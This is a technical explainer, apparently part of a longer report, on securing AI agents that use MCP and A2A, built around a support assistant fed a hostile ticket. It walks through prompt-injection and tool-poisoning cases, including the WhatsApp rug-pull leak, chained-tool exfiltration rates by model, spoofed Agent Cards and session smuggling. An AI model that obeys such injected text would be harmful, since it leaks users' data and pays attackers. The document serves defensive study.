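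The July revision added two headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, that let a gateway recognise a call to `issue_refund`. The gateway can then apply limits to each method or tool, as companies already do for other web interfaces (InfoQ, 2026). Ana's company could block the refund tool outside working hours, limit it to ten calls an hour or send every refund for approval.

The tool's name doesn't show the amount, the recipient or the text of a reply. It can also cover very different actions, since `execute_sql` might read one row or delete a table. A gateway can still parse the body to get the arguments, but the headers were meant to spare it that step.

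The extra headers that clients copy chosen arguments into can fill part of this gap. Model Context Protocol allows them for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so a refund amount could be sent as the text "45.50" or as 4,550 cents. The protocol advises against copying passwords or personal data, because network equipment may log headers. The ticket server could therefore expose the refund amount in a header, but should keep the body of a reply out of the headers.

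The July revision's detailed rules forbid gateways to treat header values as trusted input for security decisions, although its announcement stated that gateways could authorise requests directly from the headers. Any server that reads the message body must reject a request whose headers don't match it, which stops a client from labelling a refund as a search. Older versions of the protocol lack that rule, so a gateway should refuse requests that use them. Even matching headers may contain values set by an injected instruction. A gateway can safely use a header to refuse a call or demand another check, but a customer number in a header doesn't prove that Ana may open that customer's record.

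Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification adds approval for calls and a separate scan of the responses. Every part of the gateway must deny the request if it encounters an error. The NSA also recommends an outgoing proxy that allows connections only to listed addresses. This would stop an agent from posting records to an attacker's website, but it would not block the assistant's reply to the outsider, because that reply goes through the company's own ticket service, which has to be on the list.

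### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide which actions may follow. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft.

Each piece of data gets an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, it computes

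(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

Here *i* is the integrity label and *R* is the set of permitted readers. The result is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people permitted to read both sources may read it. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, since nobody can determine exactly which words influenced it.

In the theft ticket, the labels would be:

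| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's ticket | Untrusted | Ana, the outsider |
| Other customer's record | Trusted | Ana, the other customer |
| Reply based on both | Untrusted | Ana |

Before each tool call, a policy engine written in ordinary code can apply two rules. The first rule allows a consequential action, such as a refund, only if trusted data alone determined the call and its arguments. The second allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The outsider isn't permitted to read the combined reply, so the engine blocks it even if the model followed his instructions.

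The labels also cause a practical problem. Once the model reads one customer's ticket, everything it does afterwards is untrusted, and the engine would block every refund. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. For a summary of Ana's tickets, it would work like this:

1. The main model requests the tickets. The software stores each customer's text under a variable name, such as `ticket_3`, and gives the model only that name and trusted details such as the ticket number.
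2. The main model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise `ticket_3`. The quarantined model has no tools.
3. The software stores the summary under another variable name and labels it untrusted.
4. The main model passes that variable on for display to Ana without reading its contents.

The outsider's instructions reach only a model that can't call anything. They may still produce a false summary.

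For some tasks, the main model needs information from the ticket to choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer gives the outsider at most one bit of influence. A company might accept that when the answer decides whether to check a parcel's status, but if it decides whether to issue a refund, one false "yes" could be enough for the outsider to get the money.

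CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a program instead of a step-by-step plan. A model that receives only the user's request writes the program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call before carrying it out. Text in a ticket can change the values in the program but not its steps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that these checks work without changing the model, but that Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

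FIDES guarantees control only over direct flows of data, so someone who can observe which tools an agent calls might still infer confidential information from those calls. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantee does not cover poisoned ones.

### What tracking costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. An ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 attacks. With the checks on, none succeeded. The agents completed these shares of tasks when nobody attacked them:

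| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The FIDES paper emphasises that its system completed about 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. A company deciding whether to add protection would instead compare FIDES with the unprotected agent. In that comparison, the average completion rate across the four settings falls from 84% to 50%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, used the variables better and lost fewer tasks when protection was added.

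The labels in this test were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to guess where attacks will come from. They didn't count attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions, so a false ticket summary would not have appeared in the results.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the shell, the command line through which agents run programs. Earlier systems checked tools with predictable effects, but a short shell command can start a script that reads and sends almost anything. Flowsh runs each command in a restricted environment and records which files and network addresses supply data to it. It holds back file changes until the command has finished and passed the policy check, and it checks network requests before sending them. It also stores labels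 with the files, so the labels still apply in later sessions.

The team ran 17 everyday tasks three times each with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. In one setting, an ideal approver correctly answered every permission request, while in the other no approver was available. For the attacks, the team assumed the worst case, that the attacker fully controls the model as soon as it reads the hostile text.

| Defence | Tasks completed with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approver | Successful attacks without approver |
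|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Tracking outside the shell only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

With an approver, Flowsh cut requests by a factor of 5.8 compared with the permissive sandbox, but its task completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it cut requests by a factor of 22.5, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. It took 17% to 34% longer across the tests.

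Ana's tickets belong to the hardest group of tasks, which combine untrusted and confidential data. Flowsh completed 21 of 27 such runs with an approver, at about 2.5 requests per completed task, but only 6 of 27 without one. When all the data was trusted, it completed every run with or without an approver.

The results with an approver assume that the approver always decides correctly. If a real user approved requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, most attacks that reached the approval stage would succeed. Flowsh sends the user fewer approval requests and can show where the data would go, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether this leads to better decisions.

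### Labels in products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. In its main example, an agent reads a public bug report containing instructions to publish a secret file. The agent may read the file, but the software then labels the agent's context as private and blocks it from posting a public comment.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how MCP messages can carry labels in their metadata. GitHub's tool server can now label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both then can't post publicly without review, which would have prevented the leak Invariant Labs demonstrated. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents the label format and says that a separate service has to enforce the rules. GitHub's command-line assistant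 enforces some of them when an experimental setting is on, but only for selected GitHub tools.

GitHub's labels are coarse. A hostile contractor with access to a private repository could write instructions there, and the server would label them trusted. Microsoft has also released an open-source gateway that adds finer labels to existing servers. For each tool, a developer has to describe the output's structure, write a function that assigns labels and choose a policy.

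A more basic risk is that a developer forgets to label a tool. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so if the ticket tool has no label, the outsider's text counts as trusted. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That default would be safer but would block more work until developers had labelled their tools.

### The two tickets under each defence

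| Defence | Theft ticket | Refund ticket | Legitimate work it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Stops it if the filter recognises the text and withholds it | Fails if he writes only a plain false claim | Honest tickets that quote suspicious text |
| Ana's approval | Stops it if she reads the reply | Stops it if she checks the delivery herself | Every reply and refund waits for her |
| Policy on each call | Fails unless the policy remembers earlier lookups | Stops it if the carrier's record is correct | Refunds for parcels wrongly marked as delivered |
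| Data-origin tracking | Stops the reply | Stops it unless the policy accepts a yes-or-no answer from the ticket | Replies that need another customer's data, and refunds based on the ticket |

Data-origin tracking is the best of the four against the theft ticket because it works however the outsider words his instructions. It still lets ordinary replies go out. Only Ana and the customer are permitted to read a reply based on that customer's ticket and record, so the company can let the assistant send it without approval.

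This works only if the assistant handles each ticket separately or keeps the texts in variables. If it reads all twelve tickets into one context first, Ana becomes the only permitted reader of anything it writes, and the engine blocks all twelve replies.

For refunds, the company should rely on the policy that checks the carrier's record, because the outsider didn't write that record. Ana can then review the cases that fail the check, including that of the honest customer whose parcel went to the wrong door. There would be few enough for her to look at each one properly, but for some she would have only the conflicting accounts of the customer and the courier.

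## Trust across several servers and agents

Ana's assistant has so far used only the ticket server. She now connects it to two more tool servers, one for her work email and one that tracks parcels. Her client holds a separate token for each of the three. The parcel server never receives her ticket token, and the ticket server would reject the parcel token because it has the wrong audience.

That separation ends in the model's context, where the host combines the tool definitions and results of all three servers. The model reads all of this before it chooses a call, so text from the parcel server can change the calls the assistant sends to the ticket server. The ticket server still receives an ordinary call from Ana's client, with her token.

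If *G*ᵢ is the set of calls that Ana's grant allows at server *i*, injected instructions from any one of *n* servers can aim at

*G* = *G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ ∪ … ∪ *G*ₙ

Every server she adds enlarges *G* for the text of all the others, even if she chose each grant carefully.

### A hostile server that the model never called

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer demonstrated this in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025). They connected an agent in Cursor to a legitimate WhatsApp tool server and to a second server that they controlled. The second server's only tool returned a fact of the day.

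The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it but changed the second time the server started. This is the rug pull that the NSA cites. The new description contained instructions for handling WhatsApp messages. When the user later sent one, the model replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and added the user's chat history to the message.

The model never called the fact-of-the-day tool. The data left through the WhatsApp server, which correctly carried out the call it received. Running the hostile server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the server only had to supply a tool description. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, since the agent reads messages at the user's end, after decryption.

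Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the prompt showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the stolen history was outside the visible part of the text box. A client that had pinned the tool definitions would have detected the switch.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs removed the hostile server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing injected instructions. The agent leaked the user's contacts. This version was harder, and the researchers had to adapt the injected text to its surroundings. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. If so, a hostile server gives an attacker more influence. A message is much easier to arrange, though, because the attacker needs only the user's phone number. Invariant Labs gave no success rates for either version.

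### Attacks assembled from ordinary tools

In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), Zhao, Hou and colleagues studied attacks in which every server is honest. (This group, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is separate from the Zhao team that built hostile servers.) The attacker puts malicious instructions on a web page or in a message and waits for an agent to read them. The attack requires the agent to have a tool that reads outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. These tools match the conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta", but here each can come from a different server.

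The team collected 1,360 servers offering 12,230 tools from three public lists, keeping only servers packaged to run directly. A language model flagged 5,666 tools whose descriptions suggested at least one of the three abilities. The team then ran tools in a real host, and three reviewers checked the results. They confirmed at least one of the abilities in 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2% of all servers).

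| Ability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads text from outside | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |

Most of the tools that Zhao and colleagues call exploitable aren't faulty. They include email tools that send email and file tools that read files. The 8.7% therefore measures how common the necessary abilities are, not how many tools need repair. It may be too low, because about 30% of the servers required outside accounts that were hard to obtain, and several others didn't run reliably.

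Only two servers had all three abilities, so the danger comes mostly from combinations. Suppose someone installs *k* servers chosen at random from the collection. The chance that the set includes all three abilities is

*P* = 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* + Σ(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*k* − (1 − *p*₁₂₃)^*k*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of servers with ability *i*, *p*ᵢⱼ is the share with at least one of abilities *i* and *j*, and *p*₁₂₃ is the share with at least one of the three. The study's counts give about 0.15% for one server and 21% for ten. People don't choose servers at random. For example, an office assistant that reads web pages, opens files and sends email has all three abilities by design.

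To test real combinations, the team built ten chains of three tools and ran each one ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution on. The user made a routine request, such as fetching a web page. Private data reached the researchers in 36 of the 100 trials, and at least once in nine of the ten chains. The most reliable chain, which fetched a page, read a local file and sent an email, succeeded in eight of its ten trials. The chain that always failed combined tools for web pages, work plans and folders for a record collection. The team thought these tools were too unrelated for the model to connect naturally.

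The team then tried the most reliable chain with named models, in up to five host applications and with three styles of injected text:

| Model | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |

Zhao and colleagues blame the protocol's design for these attacks because it neither isolates tools from outside text nor limits what a chain may do. Their results show that the model also matters a great deal. Zero successes in 75 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 5%, by the Wilson formula that Kraishan used for the registry. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that each model behaves similarly in every host, but attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 9 of 15 trials in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in only 3 of 60 in the other four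 hosts.

Ana's company could reduce the risk by deciding which servers may share a conversation. If a conversation that reads tickets has no access to her files or email, a hostile ticket can't make the agent use them. But Ana would have to copy text between conversations herself whenever she needed to email a colleague about a ticket. Data-origin tracking can be more selective, if it also treats tool descriptions as a possible source of hostile text.

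### What an agent's published description proves

Ana's assistant can also give work to another agent. For example, it might send refund requests to a refund agent run by an outside payments company. Agents often communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google created and the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts alongside MCP.

An MCP client names a tool and fills in its inputs, whereas an A2A client describes a task and the other agent decides how to do it. A2A's guide for companies calls such agents "opaque" because they typically don't share their memory or tools with each other. Ana's assistant therefore can't inspect the refund agent's tool definitions or find out what else its model has read.

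The A2A protocol relies on the Agent Card, a file in which an agent publishes its name, skills, network addresses and login methods. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two ways to abuse it. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. An attacker can also inject instructions into the card's descriptions, and these enter the client's context just as a poisoned tool definition would.

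Version 1.0 of A2A sets out how to sign an agent card. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't affect the signature, and signs the result. A client that verifies the signature knows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this card. Ghumare adds that signing solves the problem of card integrity but not of identity. The client still has to find out whose key it is and decide whether to trust that organisation with the work.

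The signature on an agent card can include the address where the client may fetch the key. If the client accepts any such address, an attacker can sign a false card with a new key, publish the key and pass the check. The client therefore needs its own list of acceptable signers. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the operator has to maintain that list and decide what happens when someone revokes a key. It also warns that a valid signature doesn't prove that an agent is safe or reliable.

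Internet drafts propose stronger evidence. One, published through the IETF, would let an agent disclose only selected parts of a signed card. According to the draft, cards reveal all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who reads them, and nothing cryptographically verifies the agent's identity. The draft was due to expire on 1 September 2026.

IETF's *A2A Trust*, a draft from August 2026, would give agents certificates. It forbids certificates that let an agent issue more of them, because such an agent could create new agents without the draft's required checks, and every signature would still be valid. The draft states that even a fully compliant certificate establishes only identity and carries no authorisation.

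### Who wrote the task

Suppose the outsider has misled Ana's assistant by claiming in his ticket that his parcel was lost. The assistant now sends the refund agent a task to refund €45 for order 4417 on the grounds that the parcel never arrived.

A2A doesn't put the identity of a user or client in the message, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains. The client proves its identity with ordinary web credentials, such as an OAuth token, sent alongside the message. A 2025 version of the specification makes the receiving server responsible for authorising the request based on that identity.

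So the refund agent can confirm that the task came from Ana's assistant, but not where the claim about the parcel came from. For all it knows, Ana typed the claim or the carrier's record supports it. The assistant received the claim inside a tool result, where developers train models to be wary of instructions. The refund agent receives it from a known partner, in the assistant's own words, so it may be more likely to believe the claim than if it had read it in the ticket.

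The assistant could quote the ticket and label it as the customer's text, but that label would come from a model that has already been misled. Labels from data-origin tracking would be more reliable because ordinary code assigns them, though both companies' software would have to support and enforce the same labels.

Replies carry the same risk. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack called agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent hides instructions among normal messages in an established A2A conversation. The agents remember recent exchanges, so the attacker doesn't have to put everything into one suspicious message.

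An A2A agent can also pause a task to ask for more authority. If the refund agent needs approval for an unusual payment, it marks the task as needing authorisation and explains why. Ana's assistant can answer, refuse, or pause its own task and pass the request to her. According to Ghumare, pausing the task grants no authority, and a credential given during one pause can't be assumed to cover later messages. Credentials should also be sent outside the conversation, because every agent along the way could read one sent inside it.

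AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that the specification deliberately leaves open what the new permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone can revoke it. Two companies could follow the protocol and still disagree about whether Ana had approved one refund or every similar refund that day. She would also be deciding based on an explanation that an unfamiliar agent wrote and her own assistant relayed.

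### Rights that shrink at each hop

The refund agent might pass on part of the job, for example by asking a third agent to look up the delivery record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls this recursive delegation. It argues that permissions should narrow at every step. For Ana's request, they might narrow like this:

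| Party | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Ana | Everything her job allows |
| Her assistant | Read tickets, orders and delivery records; reply; refund up to €50 |
| Refund agent | Read order 4417 and its delivery record; refund up to €45 on that order |
| Delivery-records agent | Read the delivery record for order 4417 |

If *G*₀ is Ana's set of rights and *G*₁, *G*₂ and *G*₃ are the agents' sets, the rule is

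*G*₀ ⊇ *G*₁ ⊇ *G*₂ ⊇ *G*₃

This rule prevents an agent from passing on rights it doesn't have. It still allows an agent to pass on all the rights it does have, so someone has to decide which rights each job needs.

With token exchange, each agent can ask a central authorisation server for a token with fewer rights than its own. Revocation is simpler because one server issues every token, but each hop takes an extra request.

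Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let an agent narrow a token without contacting a server. A Macaroon does this with a chain of authentication codes. The service that issues it has a secret key *k*, and each holder can add a restriction *c*ᵢ:

*σ*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*σ*ᵢ = HMAC(*σ*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The holder passes on the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the newest code. The next agent can add a restriction but can't remove one, because that would take an earlier code, which it can't compute from the newest. When the token comes back, the service recomputes the chain from *k* and checks every restriction.

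South describes revocation as largely unsolved in such systems. If Ana cancels her assistant's access, tokens that other agents narrowed offline may keep working until the services that accept them receive notice of the cancellation. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets systems notify one another of such events almost immediately, but every service in the chain has to take part.

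South therefore also suggests credentials that work only a fixed number of times. The payment service would have to count the uses, since an agent can copy a token. If the service allows *m* refunds of at most *L* euros each, a misled agent can pay out no more than *mL* euros, however late the cancellation arrives.

Setting all these limits separately for each agent would take Ana a long time. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users set policies in one place and have them apply automatically to all their agents. That works best when one organisation controls the agents. When a chain crosses company boundaries, the last service has to verify a path that began with a login system it doesn't run. An IETF draft that the paper cites would handle this by exchanging one company's token for a token from the next, which would still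 identify the original user and client.

### A valid chain behind an unwanted refund

The token that reaches the delivery-records service can list everyone involved by nesting actor claims:

- subject: Ana
- current actor: delivery-records agent
- actor before that: refund agent
- first actor: Ana's assistant

The token exchange standard already lets nested claims record earlier actors in a delegation chain, but the draft that would make long chains verifiable is unfinished. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, somewhat overstates the gap when it describes delegation as "completely unaddressed for multi-hop chains".

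A chain that passes every check can still end in a payment that Ana never wanted. Suppose she asked only for a summary, but the outsider's ticket led her assistant to request the refund. The refund agent finds valid signatures, the right names in the right order and rights that narrow at every hop. The chain accurately records how Ana's authority reached the payment service, but not why the assistant used it. The narrowed rights do limit the damage to €45 on a single order.

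An agent can take an unwanted action without an attacker being involved. AGNTCY argues that an agent with a legitimate goal can pursue it by illegitimate means, and that tying authority to the agent instead of the task allows this. A token issued only for summarising tickets would have blocked this refund, but if Ana's task had included refunds, a token limited to that task would not have blocked it.

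Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, is designed for purchases and comes closer to recording what a user wants. It records the user's instruction as a signed Intent Mandate and the user's approval of a specific purchase as a signed Cart Mandate. Similar mandates for refunds would give the payment service evidence of Ana's wishes as well as her authority. But for tasks approved in advance, the agent can create the second mandate itself when the conditions of the first are met. If a false ticket leads the agent to believe that a parcel is lost, the agent can create a valid mandate for a refund that should not be made.

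Chains that start with one user also work poorly when several people share an agent. South gives the example of a finance chief's agent that answers questions in a group chat. The agent might look up salaries using the chief's permissions and post them to the whole group. A safe answer would use only data that everyone in the chat is allowed to see, but agents have no standard way to compute this intersection of permissions.

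### Whether protocol pivoting is a new kind of attack

Ana's request now crosses two protocols, MCP for the tickets and A2A for the refund agent. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, presents attacks on such combinations as a new class. The attacker gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between the two, and gains abilities that only the other provides. The preprint gives three scenarios:

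- An attacker moves from MCP to A2A and gains privileges because one side implicitly trusts what the other delegates.
- A malicious agent impersonates another over A2A and introduces capabilities on the MCP side.
- Injected text enters through one protocol and affects what the agent does through the other.

This is arguably new because, according to the preprint, each protocol's security model assumes that the protocol operates alone. A reviewer could approve Ana's ticket server under MCP's rules and the refund agent under A2A's without ever examining how a ticket becomes a task. Flaws in MCP proxy servers arose in a similar way, from the interaction between two logins that were each sound on their own.

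The argument against the new name is that every technique involved predates it. The WhatsApp demonstration and the toolchain study had already shown an attacker's influence moving between servers within MCP, and Unit 42 had described covert instructions between agents before the preprint appeared. Copied Agent Cards are ordinary impersonation, and the confused deputy problem dates from 1988. Network intruders have long used one compromised machine to reach the next, a technique security engineers call pivoting. The preprint also proposes three defences that don't depend on any protocol, which suggests that the change of protocol isn't the main cause.

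The case against calling this a new class of attack is more convincing when judged by the mechanism, because the outsider's false claim would work the same way if Ana's assistant reached the refund agent through an MCP tool instead of A2A. A new class would need an attack that works only because the two protocols differ, such as one where A2A software mistakes an MCP status for an approval. The name may still be useful to testers, since a company that tests its MCP and A2A systems separately can miss a failure between them.

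### Tracing an action to a person, a server and a text

Suppose Ana's company discovers the €45 refund a month later. An investigator starts with the payment and works backwards through the refund agent and Ana's assistant to the ticket. Each step requires a record that some program made at the time:

| Question | Record needed | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority was used? | The user named in the verified token | Each service that checks a token |
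| Which agents took part? | The actor chain and the task's identifier | Each agent |
| Which server acted, and in what form? | Its address and a hash of its tool definitions | The client |
| What did it do? | The tool, its inputs and the result | The client and the tool server |
| Did anyone approve it? | The exact prompt shown and the answer | The host |
| What text led to it? | Everything in the model's context at that moment, with its origin | The host of each agent |

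Services often can't answer even the first two questions properly. South reports that many services log an agent's call as if the user had made it. An actor claim fixes this only if the service logs both the user and the agent.

A2A helps connect the steps by giving each task an identifier and using a second identifier to group related tasks. But Ghumare notes that when a request crosses from A2A to an agent that calls MCP servers through a gateway, each layer keeps its own traces. Unless the refund agent stores the A2A task identifier with each tool call, the investigator will have to match records by time and amount. MCP only recommends that clients log tool use, so there may be no record of the call that fetched the ticket.

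The last question in the table is the hardest to answer. In the WhatsApp attack, a log of tool calls would have shown only the honest server, because the hostile one influenced the model only through its tool description. An investigator would have needed the tool definitions as well as the calls. Even a complete copy of the context doesn't prove which passage caused a call. The company could rerun the model without the ticket to check whether the model still requested the refund, but this would take many runs because a model's output varies.

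The evidence is also spread over several organisations. The payments company keeps the refund agent's context, and A2A gives Ana's company no right to read it, so the two companies would need to agree on access in their contract.

Keeping all this text creates a privacy problem, because the tickets contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. South warns that records detailed enough for an audit can also be used to track people across services. The company could store only a hash of each ticket in the log and leave the text in the ticket service. The investigator could later use the hash to confirm that a surviving ticket is the one the model read. But if the outsider has had his ticket deleted, the investigator can't recover his words from the hash.
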